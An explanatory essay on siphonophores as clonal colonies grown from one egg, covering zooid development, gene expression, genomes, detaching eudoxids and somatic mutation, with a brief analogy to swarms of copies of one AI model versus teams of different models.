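# Siphonophores as clonal collectives, and what they can and cannot tell us about groups of AI models

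## What is a siphonophore, and what does it mean for a collective to have one origin?

Siphonophores are colonial sea animals in the class Hydrozoa, part of the phylum Cnidaria, which also includes jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. Munro, Siebert and colleagues (2018) report 187 described species in *Improved phylogenetic resolution within Siphonophora (Cnidaria) with implications for trait evolution*. Most live suspended in open water, and some grow to more than 30 metres. A siphonophore looks like one animal but is a colony of many-celled bodies called zooids. The zooids stay joined, do different jobs and share one gut cavity. They all descend from a single fertilised egg.

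### Two colonies

The Portuguese man o' war (*Physalia*) is the siphonophore that people find on beaches. It hangs from a float filled with carbon monoxide and air. Part of the float stands up as a sail, so the wind pushes the animal along while tentacles up to 30 metres long trail below. *Morphology and development of the Portuguese man of war, Physalia physalis* (Munro, Vue and colleagues, 2019) describes how the bodies under the float are arranged, based on live and preserved specimens. The feeding bodies, or gastrozooids, have a mouth and no tentacle, except the first to form, which has both. The other tentacles belong to separate bodies called tentacular palpons, which have no mouth and specialise in making stinging capsules.

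When a tentacle catches a fish, the venom paralyses it and the tentacle carries it up towards the gastrozooids, which start to writhe and open their mouths. Observers have seen more than 50 gastrozooids spread over one fish 10 centimetres long. They release enzymes that digest the fish where it hangs, and the digested food passes through the main gut cavity to the rest of the colony. A tentacular palpon cannot eat, so it lives on what the gastrozooids digest. The colony reproduces through branching structures that carry small sexual bodies, which are all male or all female in any one colony.

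Ahuja, Schultz and colleagues (2026) state in *Siphonophore genome structure and the evolution of functional specialization* that the float is not a zooid, though it is often mistaken for one. Zooids arise as buds, whereas the float forms when one end of the larva folds inward. A reader of NOAA's *What is a Portuguese Man o’ War?*, a page for the general public, could easily conclude that the float is a zooid, because the page lists floating among the jobs of the colony's four specialised parts.

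The man o' war is also a rather odd siphonophore. It cannot swim, and it is the only species whose main feeding body lacks a tentacle. *Nanomia*, a slender colony perhaps 15 centimetres long, is more typical. At rest it hangs vertically from a small gas float. *Structure and function of the nervous system in the stem* (2026), a study of how *Nanomia* coordinates its swimming, describes up to 20 swimming bells in columns along the stem below the float. Further down, the stem carries gastrozooids that trap prey with their own tentacles, palpons that help with digestion, defensive bracts, and both male and female gonads. The stem also contains the nerves and a canal that distributes digested food.

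Species names in this literature need some care because classifications have changed recently. Munro and colleagues recognised a single species of man o' war in 2019, but *Population genomics of a sailing siphonophore* (2025) found at least four. Most of the laboratory work uses the *Nanomia* of the northeast Pacific, which has been called *Nanomia septata* since 2024. Earlier papers call it *Nanomia bijuga*.

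### Polyps, medusae and colonies

Cnidarians have two typical body forms. A polyp is a tube with a mouth at one end, usually surrounded by tentacles, and most polyps live attached to a surface. A medusa is the swimming bell most people call a jellyfish. In many species the two forms alternate. Polyps usually multiply asexually, while medusae swim off and reproduce sexually (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *The Portuguese man-of-war genome reveals the genetic basis of medusa loss*). The man o' war has no free-living medusa.

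A siphonophore has versions of both forms, joined together. Gastrozooids and palpons are modified polyps, while the swimming bells and sexual bodies are modified medusae that never detach. Ahuja and colleagues found some support for this in gene activity. When they matched earlier measurements from *Nanomia* to their new genome, gastrozooids and palpons resembled each other more than they resembled any other zooid, and the swimming bells grouped with the reproductive structures. However, the float also grouped with the bells and reproductive structures, and it is not a zooid. The similarities in gene activity are therefore consistent with the account but not enough to establish it, so it also depends on older evidence from anatomy.

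Animal colonies arise when asexual reproduction is not followed by physical separation, according to *Stem cells in Nanomia bijuga (Siphonophora)* (Siebert, Goetz and colleagues, 2015). *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp, grows a bud on its side that develops a mouth and tentacles, then drops off and lives alone. If the bud stayed attached and grew buds of its own, the result would be a colony. Sea squirts and bryozoans (small encrusting animals) also form colonies this way, usually with far less difference between zooids.

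### Three ways to form a collective

Bodies or cells can end up living as one unit by quite different routes.

- The offspring of one cell stay together. A human body is a familiar case: its cells all descend from one fertilised egg and never part company.
- Separate members of one species join. Two neighbouring colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, each grown from its own egg, can fuse their blood vessels where they meet if their recognition genes match closely enough.
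- Members of different species associate. A reef coral houses single-celled algae that supply it with sugar and gain shelter in return.

Staying together produces a clone, a set of cells or bodies that descend from one cell without sex and so are genetically the same apart from new mutations. A body or colony from one egg whose parts have come to differ through such mutations is a mosaic. When separate members of a species join, they form a chimera, a body or colony that contains cells from two or more fertilised eggs of that species. Mosaics and chimeras both have more than one genotype, but a mosaic has one founder and a chimera has at least two. Physical fusion does not always produce a chimera. If someone cuts a sea squirt colony in half and the halves grow back together, the reunited colony is no more a chimera than it was before the cut.

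The usual word for a partnership between species is holobiont, which means a host together with the microbes that live in and on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* traces the term to the biologist Lynn Margulis, who introduced it in 1990 for partnerships that pass from one generation to the next. Later authors broadened it to cover corals and much else. A lichen is also an association of different species, a fungus and a photosynthetic partner (green algae or cyanobacteria).

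A siphonophore is a clonal collective, a group whose members all descend from one founding cell. The human body is one too, and the main difference is that a siphonophore has an extra level, the zooid. The egg gives rise to cells, the cells make up zooids, and the zooids make up the colony. Lichens and holobionts are mixed-origin collectives, whose members come from different founders. Strictly, a siphonophore together with any microbes living on it would also count as a holobiont, so the claim about a single origin applies only to the animal.

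### Resemblance and ancestry are separate questions

Much of the trouble with siphonophores comes from confusing whether each part resembles a whole animal with whether the parts have separate ancestors. Each part, called a zooid, does resemble a whole animal, but the zooids do not have separate ancestors. Dunn and Wagner write in *The evolution and development of colony-level organization in the Siphonophora (Cnidaria, Hydrozoa)* that each zooid is homologous to a free-living solitary animal, and that each colony arises from a single zygote, or fertilised egg.

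Two structures are homologous when both derive from the same structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. Calling a gastrozooid homologous to a free-living polyp is therefore a claim about how body plans evolved, not about where a particular gastrozooid came from. Each gastrozooid grew from a bud on a colony that itself grew from an egg, and was never a free-living polyp that attached itself to the colony.

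The two questions can take any combination of answers:

| | The parts share one founding cell | The parts have separate founders |
|---|---|---|
| The part corresponds to a whole organism | A zooid in a siphonophore | An alga in a coral, a fungus in a lichen |
| The part does not correspond to a whole organism | A liver in the body that grew it | A transplanted kidney |

A transplanted kidney is the opposite case to a siphonophore. The siphonophore's parts correspond to free-living animals but all come from one egg. A kidney corresponds to no free-living animal, but a transplanted one usually comes from a different egg than the rest of the patient's body, which makes the patient a chimera in the sense above. Judging origin by appearance would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

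Zoologists often compare zooids to organs. Munro, Zapata and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora*, accept the comparison for what zooids do in the colony but reject it for how they evolved and develop. They reject it because a zooid is a many-celled body with its own distinct cell types and internal division of labour and, unlike an organ, has a free-living counterpart. The comparison does hold for ancestry, since two zooids in the same colony share a founding cell, just as a person's heart and liver do.

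Whether a part could survive alone is a separate question, only weakly related to the other two. *About Siphonophores*, an introduction from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, states that none of a siphonophore's parts could function on their own. A *Hydra* bud can live alone, even though it comes from its parent in much the same way. We would expect bodies that divide feeding, stinging and breeding among themselves to depend on each other, wherever they came from.

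The word "zooid" implied a single origin from the time the naturalist Thomas Henry Huxley coined it in 1851. According to the editorial note in Epsilon's *To Thomas Henry Huxley 17 July [1851]*, he wanted a name for a form that has an independent existence but is only one of several forms to develop from a single ovum. Huxley considered the individual to be the sum of its zooids. In his 1852 lecture *Upon Animal Individuality*, he pointed out that the egg-bearing part in siphonophores ranges from a simple outgrowth, like the one in *Hydra*, to a form as complicated as a free-swimming medusa. Because resemblance to a whole animal is a matter of degree, people could argue at length about which parts count as zooids, but whether two parts of a colony came from the same egg is a yes-or-no question.

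Huxley's way of counting individuals is harder to accept. Taken literally, it counts identical twins as one individual, since they too come from a single ovum. Biologists still differ over whether to call a siphonophore one individual or many, and *Global Diversity and Review of Siphonophorae (Cnidaria: Hydrozoa)* uses "individuals" for whole colonies. Nothing below depends on that choice, because the parts of a colony share a founder whether we count them as forty animals or one.

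The evidence that a colony grows from a single egg is direct for *Nanomia*. Siebert and colleagues describe its life cycle from egg and sperm, through a larva a day and a half old, to the young colony with its first working swimming bell, and Ahuja and colleagues note that the species has bred in culture over several generations. The evidence is less complete for the man o' war, the species most people have in mind. Nobody has seen its egg or its earliest larva. The smallest specimen on record is 2 millimetres long and already has a float and a developing first zooid, so its earlier development has to be inferred from preserved larvae and from relatives such as *Nanomia*. The inference looks safe, because a 2-millimetre larva with one feeding body, followed by larger larvae with more and more buds, is what we would expect if the colony grew from a single founder.

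### From colonies to copies of a model

The comparison with AI depends on ancestry and requires four terms. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to an input. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and context (the text and data it is working from). A same-model swarm is many instances of one model that work on a common task or share a channel. A mixed-model team is a group of AI agents (programs that use a model to pursue a task over many steps) that run on different models.

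The thesis to be tested is that siphonophores are evidence about groups of copies but not about groups of unlike members. On this view, a siphonophore corresponds to a swarm of copies of one model, while lichens and holobionts are better parallels for a team of different models.

"Unlike" has to mean unlike in origin here, because zooids differ greatly in build and behaviour. In the man o' war, the work of an ordinary gastrozooid is divided between two bodies, a tentacular palpon and a gastrozooid. Munro and colleagues compared gene activity in the two and found 976 genes more active in the mature tentacular palpon and 606 more active in the mature gastrozooid. Both bodies carry the genome of one egg but use different parts of it. Similarly, two instances of a model run on the same weights when one is told to write code and the other to look for faults in it.

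That likeness is suggestive but may be superficial. The biological half of the thesis is a claim about descent, which biologists can settle by studying embryos and genomes. The AI half assumes that shared weights affect instances in something like the way shared descent affects zooids, and we can test that only by observing how models behave in groups. If copies of one model pursued conflicting goals as readily as different models do, the siphonophore would be the wrong analogy for them, even if the biological claim were correct.

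## How does one fertilised egg become a colony of different bodies?

A *Nanomia* colony starts as a single polyp, and the rest grows from that polyp's body. Siebert and colleagues give a timetable for its early development. A day and a half after fertilisation, the embryo is a planula, the simple larva typical of cnidarians. At two days it has a bud that will become a tentacle. Half a day later, a float is forming at one end, and the protozooid, the colony's first feeding body, has its mouth at the other. After a week the larva has two tentacles with stinging side branches. By day 20 it has a protective bract, and new zooids are budding from one side of the protozooid.

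The protozooid then lengthens into a long tube, more zooids appear along it, and the first swimming bell starts to work. This tube becomes the stem of the adult colony. The stem is therefore the body of the first animal, with all the later ones attached to its side, rather than a link that formed between existing animals.

### Two growth zones

Many colonial animals can add new bodies almost anywhere, but a siphonophore adds nearly all of its bodies in one or two small regions called growth zones. *Nanomia* has two growth zones. One lies just below the float and makes the swimming bells. The other lies below the bells and makes the bodies that feed, digest, protect and reproduce.

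Each growth zone has a small protrusion called the horn. In the lower zone, a bud called a pro-bud forms at the horn's tip and divides into several smaller buds as it matures, which zoologists call pro-bud subdivision. The outer end of the pro-bud becomes a gastrozooid, and the other buds become palpons, bracts and the beginnings of the sexual bodies. Together they form a cormidium, a cluster of zooids that repeats along the stem. The stem lengthens within the growth zone, so each cormidium moves down as new ones form above it.

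The youngest cormidia are therefore at the top and the oldest at the bottom, so researchers can see every stage of a zooid's development in one colony. The layout is also very regular. Each palpon has one male cluster of sexual bodies and one or two female clusters at its base, and the male and female sides swap from one palpon to the next. Some parts form outside the growth zones, as older cormidia keep adding palpons and sexual clusters at their upper ends.

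To see where cells divide, Siebert and colleagues kept six colonies for five hours in seawater containing a chemical marker. Cells take up the marker when they copy their DNA, so any cell that divided in those hours showed up under the microscope. Marked cells were dense in both horns, in young buds and in the stem beside the growth zones, but there were few or none further down the stem. Mature zooids had mostly stopped growing too, apart from places such as the base of the tentacle, which keeps producing new tissue. The researchers did not count the cells, so their results show where growth happens but not how fast.

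### Where the stem cells lie

Hydrozoans have stem cells called interstitial cells, or i-cells, because they sit in the gaps between the cells of the body's lining. Siebert and colleagues looked for i-cells in *Nanomia* by staining colonies for the activity of five genes that mark these cells in other hydrozoans. They then checked some of the stained regions under the microscope for cells shaped like i-cells.

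All five genes were active at the tip of the horn and in the youngest buds. As a zooid matured, their activity shrank to a few regions, and it had mostly disappeared in the oldest zooids. The stem between the zooids showed no sign of i-cells.

In *Hydractinia*, a colonial relative that lives attached to a surface, runners connect the polyps. I-cells occur throughout the runners, so a new polyp can grow at many points. No two colonies of the same species have exactly the same layout. Siphonophores, by contrast, grow very precisely. Siebert and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their i-cells are confined to the growth zones, where each pro-bud divides in a fixed pattern. This confinement may also make siphonophores worse at regrowing lost parts, a weakness that earlier researchers had noticed.

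This is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it is a comparison between species that differ in many other ways. Nobody has put i-cells into the stem of a *Nanomia* to see whether its layout becomes irregular. The staining showed that the five genes were active in the same region, but not that they were active in the same cells. Some of the genes are also active in germ cells and in cells that have already started to specialise.

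The markers are active where older cormidia add palpons and sexual clusters, but not in the surrounding stem, so it is unclear how these places came to have i-cells. The cells may have been carried down in the cormidium since it was a bud. They could also have migrated along the stem, but then some should have been visible there, and none were. Or ordinary lining cells may have turned back into stem cells.

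By the time a bud forms, several lines of cells descended from the egg are contributing to it, so a zooid does not grow from a single i-cell. Young buds contain lining cells as well as i-cells, and the stem lengthens by cell division in regions where i-cell markers are not expressed. Nobody yet knows which cell types a siphonophore's i-cells can produce. In *Hydractinia* they can produce every type, but in *Hydra* they cannot produce lining cells.

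### How the man o' war differs

Not all siphonophores develop by pro-bud subdivision. *Complex colony-level organization of the deep-sea siphonophore Bargmannia elongata* (Dunn, 2005) described it in that species, and Dunn and Wagner then examined six more siphonophores. They concluded that it arose in the ancestor of the Codonophora, the group that contains all siphonophores except the cystonects, which include the man o' war. In the cystonects they examined, the feeding and reproductive parts grow from separate buds, as they do in other hydrozoans.

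Dunn and Wagner propose that pro-bud subdivision made possible the extreme division of labour in the Codonophora. It may have helped, but it cannot be necessary for specialisation in general, because the man o' war lacks it and still has two kinds of body in place of the ordinary gastrozooid.

In Munro and colleagues' 2019 account of the man o' war, the larva begins with a float and a protozooid, much as *Nanomia* does. Three folds then appear on the larva's underside, between the float's tip and the protozooid, and become two gastrozooids and a tentacular palpon. More buds form in front of and behind these three, and a second series grows at their bases, all on the left in some colonies and all on the right in others.

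Another growth zone opens next to the protozooid. The two zones move apart as the body lengthens, and new zooids fill the gap only later. Once the float has fully expanded and the colony floats at the surface, growth turns downward and the zooids begin to form branches. The adult has a dense three-dimensional tangle of zooids rather than a line of clusters in order of age, and Munro and colleagues avoid the word "cormidium" for any part of it.

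The sequence was inferred from preserved larvae, so its details are open to dispute. The Japanese zoologist Okada, who studied the larvae earlier, put the first two gastrozooids in the opposite order, perhaps because one of them is larger in older specimens. The two accounts differ only in this order, and in both the buds grow out of the larva.

The position of a bud can also help biologists identify a body. Huxley thought that the part now called the tentacular palpon was a pouch at the base of a tentacle, not a zooid. Totton, a later specialist, thought it was the swollen base of a gastrozooid that had separated from the rest. Munro and colleagues found that the gastrozooid and the tentacular palpon grow from separate buds and hang from separate stalks. They conclude that the palpon is a distinct zooid that evolved from a gastrozooid.

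### Same genome, different work

The zooids of a colony share a genome, apart from new mutations, so their differences must come mostly from how they use it and from where and when each one develops.

Age and position alone can produce a division of labour, even among zooids of one type. *Multi-jet propulsion organized by clonal development in a colonial siphonophore* (Costello, Colin and colleagues, 2015) measured the jet from each bell of swimming *Nanomia* by filming at 1,000 frames a second and tracking tiny glass beads in the water. The youngest bells are small and weak, but they sit at the top of the column, far from the point around which it turns, and their jets point more to the side. This gives them the most leverage, so they do most of the steering. The older, larger bells lower down supply most of the thrust.

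In one colony of nine bells, two contractions by a single bell near the top turned the column by about 50 degrees. Costello and colleagues also calculated that the top bell's turning force would fall by about a quarter if it stayed in place but angled its jet like the oldest bell's. Most of its steering advantage therefore comes from its position.

The types of zooid also differ in how active their genes are. In a 2022 study of gene expression, Munro and colleagues dissected zooids from seven species, using at least two colonies of each. They extracted the RNA, the working copies that cells make of active genes, and measured how much came from each gene. The samples covered five main types of zooid and the float, plus a few types found in only one of the species.

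A zooid's gene activity depended far more on its type than on the colony it came from. Although the colonies were wild and had lived at different depths, zooids of the same type from different colonies of a species usually had very similar gene activity. The active genes also suited each type's function. Genes for breaking down proteins and chitin, the material of crustacean shells, were highly active in gastrozooids, while genes for building sperm tails were highly active in the male sexual bodies.

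The study also compared pairs of closely related zooids within a species:

| Species | Bodies compared | Known differences | Genes more active in the first | Genes more active in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physalia physalis* | Tentacular palpon and gastrozooid | Structure and function | 976 | 606 |
| *Bargmannia elongata* | White and yellow gastrozooids | Size and colour | 8 | 36 |
| *Agalma elegans* | B-palpon and gastric palpon | Position, development and possibly size | 1 | 2 |

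These counts are only roughly comparable, because the number of genes that pass a statistical test depends partly on the number of samples. Still, the gap between about 1,600 genes and three is too large to dismiss. The two kinds of *Agalma* palpon look like one kind of body growing in two places, whereas the two *Physalia* zooids have become very different.

Gene activity is harder to compare across species, because raw counts also depend on features of each species' genes, such as their length, that have nothing to do with how active they are. Among 3,174 genes shared by the four best-sampled species, activity in 2,125 varied mainly with the species and in only 168 mainly with the type of zooid or tissue. Taken at face value, this would mean that a gastrozooid has more in common with a swimming bell of its own species than with a gastrozooid of another. Munro and colleagues therefore also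 used ratios within each species, which cancel out the effects of those gene features. Overall, they judged that zooids with the same function have largely consistent patterns of gene activity across species, with some large shifts in particular lineages.

### What the *Nanomia* genome adds

Siphonophores make so many kinds of body that their genomes might be unusual. In July 2026 Ahuja and colleagues published a genome for *Nanomia septata*, assembled to the level of whole chromosomes. It comes from a single colony that a remotely operated vehicle collected 447 metres down off California. They also sequenced 20 other *Nanomia* specimens from the Pacific, Atlantic and Mediterranean in less detail, mainly to tell the species apart.

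Using the zooid RNA from the 2022 study, Ahuja and colleagues found 3,816 genes whose activity differed among zooid tissues and stages, about one in seven of the 26,323 they had identified. Of these, 3,782 had a pattern specific to one type of zooid, and only 34 had a pattern that several types shared. Most of the 3,782 were unusually active in mature female sexual clusters or developing swimming bells.

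Here, a "specific" gene is one whose activity stood out in one type of zooid, though it may still be active in others. The list is also likely to be incomplete, since on average only 41% of the RNA fragments matched the new reference. The researchers used a cautious method to identify genes and accept that it may have missed some.

Ahuja and colleagues then tested two ways the genome might have changed to allow such different bodies. First, siphonophores might have gained extra copies of the genes that lay out an animal's body, such as the homeobox and *Wnt* genes. But *Nanomia septata* has 60 homeobox genes, compared with about 60 to 80 in other hydrozoans, and its nine *Wnt* genes are also an ordinary number. Second, genes that work together in one type of zooid might have moved close together on the chromosomes, where they could share controls. This was true only of genes active in the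 male sexual bodies, including genes for making sperm. Such clustering is not special to siphonophores, and Ahuja and colleagues think it reflects the peculiar needs of sperm.

The genome is odd in other ways. It has eight chromosomes where related hydrozoans have 15, and repeated sequences make up nearly 64% of it. But siphonophores differ from their relatives in so many ways, including life in open water, that nobody can yet connect these oddities to the colony's structure. Genome size is especially unlikely to explain that structure, because the closely related *Nanomia bijuga*, long taken for the same species, has a genome less than half as large.

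Ahuja and colleagues found no genomic feature clearly associated with the complexity of the colony, but one may still exist. They tested gene families and gene positions, so they could have missed a small change in the DNA that controls when a gene switches on. Such a change could have large effects without adding or moving a gene.

### What gene activity cannot show

The expression studies show which genes are active in a developing or finished zooid, but not what made a bud become that type of zooid. For example, genes for digestive enzymes are active in a gastrozooid because it digests food, so their activity is more likely a result of becoming a gastrozooid than the cause.

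Both studies also used RNA from whole zooids or large pieces of them, which mixes many types of cell. A swimming bell contains a lot of muscle, so muscle genes will appear highly active in it even if its muscle cells behave like those elsewhere in the colony. To find what determines a zooid's type, researchers would need to switch off a gene in a young bud, or move the bud, and see whether it grew into a different type.

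Two studies have found plausible candidates for the genes that make the bodies differ. Munro and colleagues found 92 likely transcription factors, genes that control other genes, that were more active in one or more zooids. Ahuja and colleagues found that genes of the *Fox* family, which help medusae develop in other cnidarians, were unusually active in two of the colony's modified medusae, the developing swimming bells and the female sexual clusters.

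Position along the stem may help determine what each bud becomes. In a 2026 preprint, Oguchi, Yao and colleagues measured gene activity along the stem of another siphonophore, *Agalma okenii*. *Axial Patterning Beyond the Individual* reports that *Hox* and *Wnt* genes, which help to lay out the head-to-tail axis in many animals, are active in different regions of the stem, and that these regions match the growth zones and the arrangement of the zooids. If siphonophores lay out their colonies using an old system for laying out a single body, they would not have needed many new genes, which would fit what Ahuja and colleagues found. This too is a correlation, though, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

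### Members that leave the colony

The zooids of *Nanomia* stay attached to a common stem, but in many other siphonophores whole clusters break off and live on their own. *Global Diversity and Review of Siphonophorae* describes this in the calycophorans, a large group within the Codonophora. When a mature cormidium reaches the end of the stem, it detaches and becomes a eudoxid, a small free-swimming cluster that carries out the sexual part of the life cycle.

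Mańko, Munro and Leclère (2024), in *The evolution of an individual-like dispersive stage in colonial siphonophores*, worked out how a cormidium forms in *Chelophyes appendiculata*. The study is a preprint, and its March 2025 version had not been peer reviewed. A cormidium in this species has a gastrozooid, a bract and a sexual body that can pump like a swimming bell. It forms without pro-bud subdivision, although *Chelophyes* belongs to the Codonophora. The first bud becomes the gastrozooid, and the other two bodies then bud from its stalk.

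Colonies that swam freely in a dish hit the walls and broke up at random, so the researchers immobilised the swimming bells of eight colonies and put two more colonies in large containers. In all 20 releases they recorded, only the rearmost cormidium on the stem came off. In the 14 cases where they recorded its stage of development, it had reached the last of four stages.

Maturity only partly explains the order in which cormidia are released. Pieces of stem cut from the colony released all of their third-stage cormidia, but none of 102 second-stage cormidia came off. When a stem was cut in two, each piece released its cormidia in order from its own rear end, and both began at nearly the same time. Mańko and colleagues infer that in an intact stem, some signal from the rear holds back the cormidia in front, though they have not identified it.

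The stem breaks at a ring of muscle just behind the gastrozooid of the second-to-last cormidium. The ring tightens, the stem behind it contracts lengthwise several times, and the last cormidium detaches. The ring then stays closed, probably to stop the colony's gut from leaking.

To test whether release needs muscle, the researchers put pieces of stem in a magnesium chloride solution that blocks muscle contraction. Only 2 of 44 cormidia came off, while all 19 in plain seawater came off within 22 hours. The blocked cormidia kept developing but stayed joined by a thin strand of stem. Because the solution relaxes every muscle in the piece, the experiment on its own shows that release needs muscle, but not that it needs this ring. The evidence for the ring is time-lapse video that shows it tightening before each break.

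A newly released cormidium, called a eudoxid, absorbs its leftover piece of stem within about four hours. Its bract swells, probably by taking in water, and the eudoxid becomes buoyant. It can feed itself, swimming in circles with its tentacle spread much as the whole colony does. Eudoxids look so different from attached cormidia that naturalists described them as separate species. Zoologists recognised the mistake in 1853, but descriptions of new eudoxid "species" continued to appear.

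Eudoxids are also common. *Hydrographic Processes Driven by Seasonal Monsoon System Affect Siphonophore Assemblages* gives counts for *Chelophyes appendiculata* in the western North Pacific in four months of the year, and eudoxids outnumbered colonies in all four. In August there were about 71 eudoxids and only 0.05 colonies per 100 cubic metres of water. This is not true of all species, since the related *Chelophyes contorta* had very few eudoxids.

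Eudoxids matter for the comparison with AI because, like copies of a model, they are not physically joined to one another. They come from the same egg as the rest of the colony and remain part of the same clone, but they can separate from it, drift into different water and catch their own food. Once separated, they no longer share a gut with the colony, so they get none of the food it eats. A eudoxid also cannot grow into a new colony. It can bud only sexual bodies, and the next colony has to begin with another fertilised egg.

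## How genetically uniform is a colony, and can colonies be mixed?

Biologists have watched *Nanomia* colonies grow from single embryos, and they infer from this that all the zooids in a colony carry the same genome. A short search of PubMed and the web found no study that had tested this directly in any siphonophore by comparing the DNA of several zooids from one colony. It also found no test of whether two siphonophore colonies can fuse.

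The inference that a colony's zooids are genetically identical is still a good one, because buds form from the colony's own cells and a dividing cell passes a copy of its DNA to each daughter cell. Siebert and colleagues call zooids "genetically identical" in the introduction to their stem-cell study, as do Munro and colleagues in their 2018 work on how siphonophores are related. Both mention this as background.

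### What the existing data can tell us

The *Nanomia* genome does not show whether a colony is genetically uniform, because it came from pooled tissue. Ahuja and colleagues extracted DNA from two pieces of one colony, weighing 180 and 500 milligrams, and combined it. Their most accurate long reads totaled 54.2 billion bases, enough to cover a genome of 1.8 billion bases about 30 times. If a second genotype had made up 5% of the tissue, it would have supplied only one or two of the 30 reads at a typical position, and these would have been easy to mistake for errors.

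Genome assembly is meant to produce two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and one step removes surplus versions. An even mixture of two unrelated colonies would probably still have made the assembly much messier. The genome is therefore weak evidence that the one colony sequenced was not such a mixture.

The data for a better test may already exist. Munro and colleagues took RNA from separate zooids for their 2022 study. This RNA contains the sequences of the active genes, so someone could check whether zooids from one colony have the same variants in those genes.

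The nearest thing to a direct test comes from corals. In *Spatial distribution of conspecific genotypes within chimeras of the branching coral*, Guerrini, Shefy and colleagues (2021) compared 54 fragments from ten *Stylophora pistillata* colonies that they had no reason to think were mixed. They used eight microsatellites, places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a variable number of times. All the fragments from the same colony matched. Eight markers cover very little of the genome, so the match is better evidence against a second founder than against mutation.

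A single embryo could also come from more than one fertilised egg. The Scientist's *Chimeras on the rise* describes sea anemones that apparently became chimeras during breeding, before the young had settled. If two siphonophore embryos fused early enough, the colony might look normal despite coming from two eggs. This is only a possibility, but comparing the DNA of several zooids could test for it too.

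### Mutations during growth

Even with a single founder, the zooids cannot match at every base, because cells make occasional errors when they copy their DNA. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. One set of *Nanomia septata* chromosomes has about 1.7 billion bases, so a cell with two sets has about 3.4 billion. Assume one mutation per billion bases per cell division, a round number that nobody has measured in a siphonophore. Then:

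3.4 × 10⁹ bases × 10⁻⁹ mutations per base per division = 3.4 mutations per division

Each daughter cell would start with three or four new mutations. If the lines leading to two cells in different zooids separated 30 divisions ago (also an assumed figure), each line would have gained about 102 mutations. The two cells would then differ at about 204 places, or one base in 17 million.

The total for the colony is much larger, since every cell adds mutations of its own. A colony of a million cells would contain more than three million different mutations, but most would be in only one cell or a few.

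The true mutation rate could be quite different. *Spatially restricted coral bleaching as an ecological manifestation of within-colony heterogeneity* notes that mutation rates may be orders of magnitude higher in body cells than in the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. At ten times the assumed rate, a cell would gain 34 mutations per division, but the two cells above would still match at more than 99.9999% of bases.

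Measured mutation rates are hard to use in this calculation because they are in different units. *Variation in phenotype, genotype, and somatic diversity among asexual Schmidtea mediterranea planarians* estimates about 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per base per generation in a flatworm that reproduces by splitting. The estimate falls to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ if it includes only new mutations that also appear in the next generation grown from the tail. A flatworm generation involves many cell divisions, so neither figure can be used directly.

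In *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age*, Conn, Renton and colleagues (2026) studied how mutations spread through a coral colony. They sequenced whole genomes from several places on each of eight colonies of *Acropora palmata*, a Caribbean reef coral. Each sample contained three or four polyps. Seven of the colonies were only six to ten years old, but they already had many mutations.

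None of these mutations had spread to every cell in a sample. A new mutation normally affects one of a cell's two copies of a chromosome, so a mutation present in every cell would appear in half of the reads, and all of these appeared in fewer. In one colony, Conn and colleagues also compared 28 samples from along a branch and found that samples closer together were no more genetically alike than samples farther apart. They suggest several possible reasons, including that each new polyp grows from a large pool of stem cells, which makes it hard for any one mutation to spread throughout the polyp.

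If siphonophores are like corals in this respect, each zooid is a mixture of genetically very slightly different cells, and neighbouring zooids contain overlapping mixtures, so a zooid has no distinct genotype of its own. That would fit what we know of *Nanomia*, where several lines of cells contribute to each bud, but nobody knows how many stem cells in the growth zone take part.

Sequencing errors can easily inflate counts of rare mutations. For *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal*, researchers prepared each DNA sample from another coral, *Acropora hyacinthus*, for sequencing twice and accepted a mutation only if it appeared both times. This removed more than 90% of the apparent mutations.

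When biologists call zooids "genetically identical", then, they can reasonably mean that the zooids form a clone. They cannot mean that every base is the same, or even that all the cells in one zooid are. The differences are small enough that relatedness within the colony is still 1 for practical purposes. (Fine-tuned variants of an AI model raise a similar question, since they start from the same weights and then diverge.)

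### A hydrozoan colony that grows by fusion

Members of a colony can share tissue and a gut without being clones of one another. *Ectopleura larynx* is a hydrozoan, like the siphonophores, and lives attached to docks and rocks. Its colonies can have hundreds of polyps joined by continuous tissue around a shared gut cavity, and they look just like colonies that grew by budding. But most of their growth comes from young polyps that settle on the colony and fuse with it.

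*Ectopleura* descends from solitary ancestors that had lost the ability to keep budding. A young polyp that lands on a bare surface branches into four to six polyps and then stops. Apart from some regrowth after injury, the colony can then grow only by adding sexually produced polyps. Females brood their young until the young become small polyps, and many of these settle on or near the parent colony.

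Chang, Orive and Cartwright (2018), in *Nonclonal coloniality*, studied how the polyps in a colony are related. They collected colonies from eight places in Maine and Northern Ireland and picked 5 to 15 polyps at random from each colony. They used RAD-Seq, in which an enzyme cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs and a machine reads the bases next to each cut. This samples the same small fraction of the genome in every polyp, so many polyps can be compared cheaply. After removing poor-quality data, they had 19 colonies from four places.

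To interpret the differences between polyps, Chang and colleagues simulated the offspring that members of each colony would have if they could mate with one another. They cannot in reality, because each colony is all male or all female, but the simulation showed how much variation sexual reproduction could produce from the genes already in the colony. Pairs of polyps then fell into three classes:

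| Difference between two polyps | Likely relationship |
|---|---|
| Smaller than in the simulated offspring | Members of one clone |
| Within the simulated range | Siblings, or parent and offspring |
| Larger than the simulated range | No close family relationship |

Eighteen of the 19 colonies had at least one pair of clones, as we would expect from the early budding and the regrowth after injury. Sixteen also had pairs in one or both of the other classes.

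The evidence for unrelated polyps is better than the evidence for siblings. In every pair in the third class, there were places in the genome where one polyp had two copies of one variant and the other polyp had two copies of another. A mutation changes one copy at a time, so a clone would need two separate mutations at the same place to produce this pattern. RAD-Seq sometimes misses one of a polyp's two variants, which could make the pattern appear where it doesn't exist, but Chang and colleagues found no sign that these places had fewer reads than others.

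Most of the statistical methods used to sort the pairs into groups favoured two groups over three. Unrelated pairs formed their own group, while clones and siblings tended to be grouped together. This is unsurprising because the species has very little genetic variation, and sequencing errors account for most of the apparent differences between clones.

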